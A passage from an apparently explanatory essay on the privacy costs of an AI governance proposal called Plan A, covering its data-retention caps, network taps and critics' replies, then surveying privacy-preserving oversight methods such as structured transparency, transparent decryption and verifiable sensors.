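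| Kind of AI use | Cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the total if all three caps are full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | About 0.0001%, or one in a million |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | About 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | About 99.9% |

One of the plan's authors replied to the critic without disputing these figures.

The alarming share of one in a million refers to computing power rather than conversations. The estimates Cankaya uses for a fleet of 200,000 chips imply that 100,000 chips could answer about 8.5 billion requests a day, or roughly one for every person on Earth. People could still ask private questions, though the critic says they could ask only comparatively weak models. Companies that design products with AI, or politicians who plan campaigns with it, would mostly have to use AI that leaves records. The share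 would be larger at first, about one in 2,000 of the computing power the scenario expects the world to have at the start of 2029.

"Probabilistic" presumably means that providers would keep a random sample of conversations. If they kept 1%, any one conversation would probably stay private. But for someone who had ten conversations a day, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would be stored within a month.

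The critic also says that the plan's network taps would give governments physical access to everything people ask an AI. Taps don't have to work this way, since those that Cankaya and colleagues designed send out only fingerprints. Their design protects rival states' secrets from each other, but it doesn't protect citizens from their own government, because the original data stays with the state that owns the data centre and with that state's companies. The design also conflicts with zero data retention, because nobody can check a fingerprint against a conversation that the provider has deleted. This may be why the plan limits private use.

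Privacy-preserving audits could reduce the conflict, but according to the interview summary, engineers still need to build the tools for them. Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan's monitoring technology as a whole would take one or two years to get ready.

Another critic, Séb Krier, who used to work for the UK government, argues that the plan's checks would detect a country that broke the deal but wouldn't prevent a government from abusing the machinery. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the US government can already see what happens in data centres and that the president already has emergency powers over companies. It argues that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what the US government can see now.

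This reply is only partly convincing. The public would see the code that trains AI models, but people couldn't learn from it who was reading their conversations. Companies can also resist the government's existing power in ways that a permanent tap might prevent. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. For Pettit, it matters greatly whether a company can refuse and get a hearing, even if the government often wins.

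The author who answered *Is it Actually a Deal?* argued more convincingly that Plan A would still work reasonably well with a much larger private share and without its ban on new open-weight models. If so, the plan could adopt a higher cap. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a shutdown, and that any plan could turn authoritarian. But Plan A includes elaborate threats to keep either country from leaving the deal, and the critic found nothing comparable to make either government respect zero data retention.

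In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander rejects the charge that Plan A's chip rules would create a surveillance state. He compares them to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, which is annoying but hasn't created a dystopia. He also notes that AI companies already watch their users. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated months earlier whether to tell the police about the killer's chats. Alexander argues that Plan A's zero data retention would end this kind of monitoring.

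His comparison is convincing for chips but weak for conversations, because a prescription database shows who bought Xanax but not everything they told their doctor. And if the critic's caps are right, zero data retention would cover only a small fraction of AI use. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and omit those that spread it. He also doubts that people could easily turn to foreign models, because foreign companies generally block American users when the US government tells them to.

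### Oversight that exposes less

Several researchers have looked for ways to give overseers the facts they need without showing them everything else. Andrew Trask and colleagues described a general approach in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a chatbot recommends one political party. The approach has five parts:

- Input privacy: the regulator gets the answer without seeing any conversations.
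- Output privacy: the answer doesn't reveal anything about a particular person. If 41 people in a town asked about bankruptcy, and the count without Ana is 40, then Ana asked. A little random noise in each count hides this.
- Input verification: the regulator can check that the conversations are genuine.
- Output verification: the regulator can check the calculation, for instance with a zero-knowledge proof.
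- Flow governance: nobody can change these arrangements alone.

Transparent decryption, which the computer scientist Mark Ryan proposed in 2017, prevents anyone from reading a private record without leaving evidence. The system encrypts the records and splits the key among several trustees. In a toy example, the key 37 could become the shares 62, 15 and 60. They add up to 137, and the last two digits are the key. Any two trustees together still know nothing about the key, because the third share could be any number. Each trustee helps decrypt a record only after the request appears in a transparency log. The trustees could also limit requests. At 100 a day, it would take 27 years to open the files of a million people.

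American experience with ordinary logs suggests that this kind of evidence can help. Intelligence agencies collect messages from foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the FBI can search those messages, sometimes for information about Americans. Government reviewers found more than 278,000 improper searches in the FBI's records, according to a court opinion released in 2023. In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that staff had to choose to include these messages in a search. Searches about Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022. Excluding some 1.9 million earlier searches from one hacking investigation, the number still fell by roughly 90%. The logs alone don't explain the drop, because the reviewers had access to them and a court could demand changes.

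Nielsen has suggested "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance whose subjects can check that it does only the limited job they agreed to. SecureDNA, a service that compares orders for synthetic DNA with a list of dangerous sequences, comes close. It uses cryptography to hide the order from the service and the list from the customer. But because the list is secret, customers can't see whether someone has added a harmless sequence to it.

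Apple ran into this problem in 2021, when it planned to compare photos on people's iPhones with fingerprints of known child-abuse images. Critics feared that governments would demand that Apple add political images. Apple promised to use only fingerprints that child-protection groups in at least two countries had submitted independently, and to publish a hash that would let users confirm that everyone had the same list. Many critics still thought the plan depended too much on Apple's ability to resist governments. Apple abandoned it in December 2022.

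Buterin's ideas about open hardware extend to cameras and other sensors in public places. If outsiders can inspect every layer of a device, they can check what it records and what it sends out. They could also take apart a random sample of devices to look for hidden recorders.

All four approaches can show that a system follows its present rules. The table shows what would stop the operator from changing them later.

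| Approach | What stops a change | How it could still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured transparency | Several parties share control and must all agree | The parties agree among themselves, or a new law overrules them |
| Transparent decryption | Trustees refuse requests that aren't in the log | Enough trustees collude, or a court orders them to stay silent |
| Provably beneficial surveillance | The subjects can check each new version of the program | The program stays the same while someone changes its secret list |
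| Verifiable sensors | Devices reveal which software they run, and inspectors take samples | The operator openly installs an update that nobody has the power to refuse |

Independent trustees help against a rogue official, but they offer much less protection against a legislature that wants broader surveillance. In 2004 and 2005, intruders whom investigators never conclusively identified tapped about 100 mobile phones in Greece, including the prime minister's. They secretly activated wiretapping functions that the manufacturer had built into the network's equipment for lawful use. So it is safer not to build a surveillance capability than to build it and forbid its use, especially when the benefit is small.

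A society that does decide to build one can make the permission expire. The American law behind the FBI's searches lapses unless Congress renews it, which gives opponents a regular chance to contest it. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and in 2024 it also expanded the range of companies that have to help.
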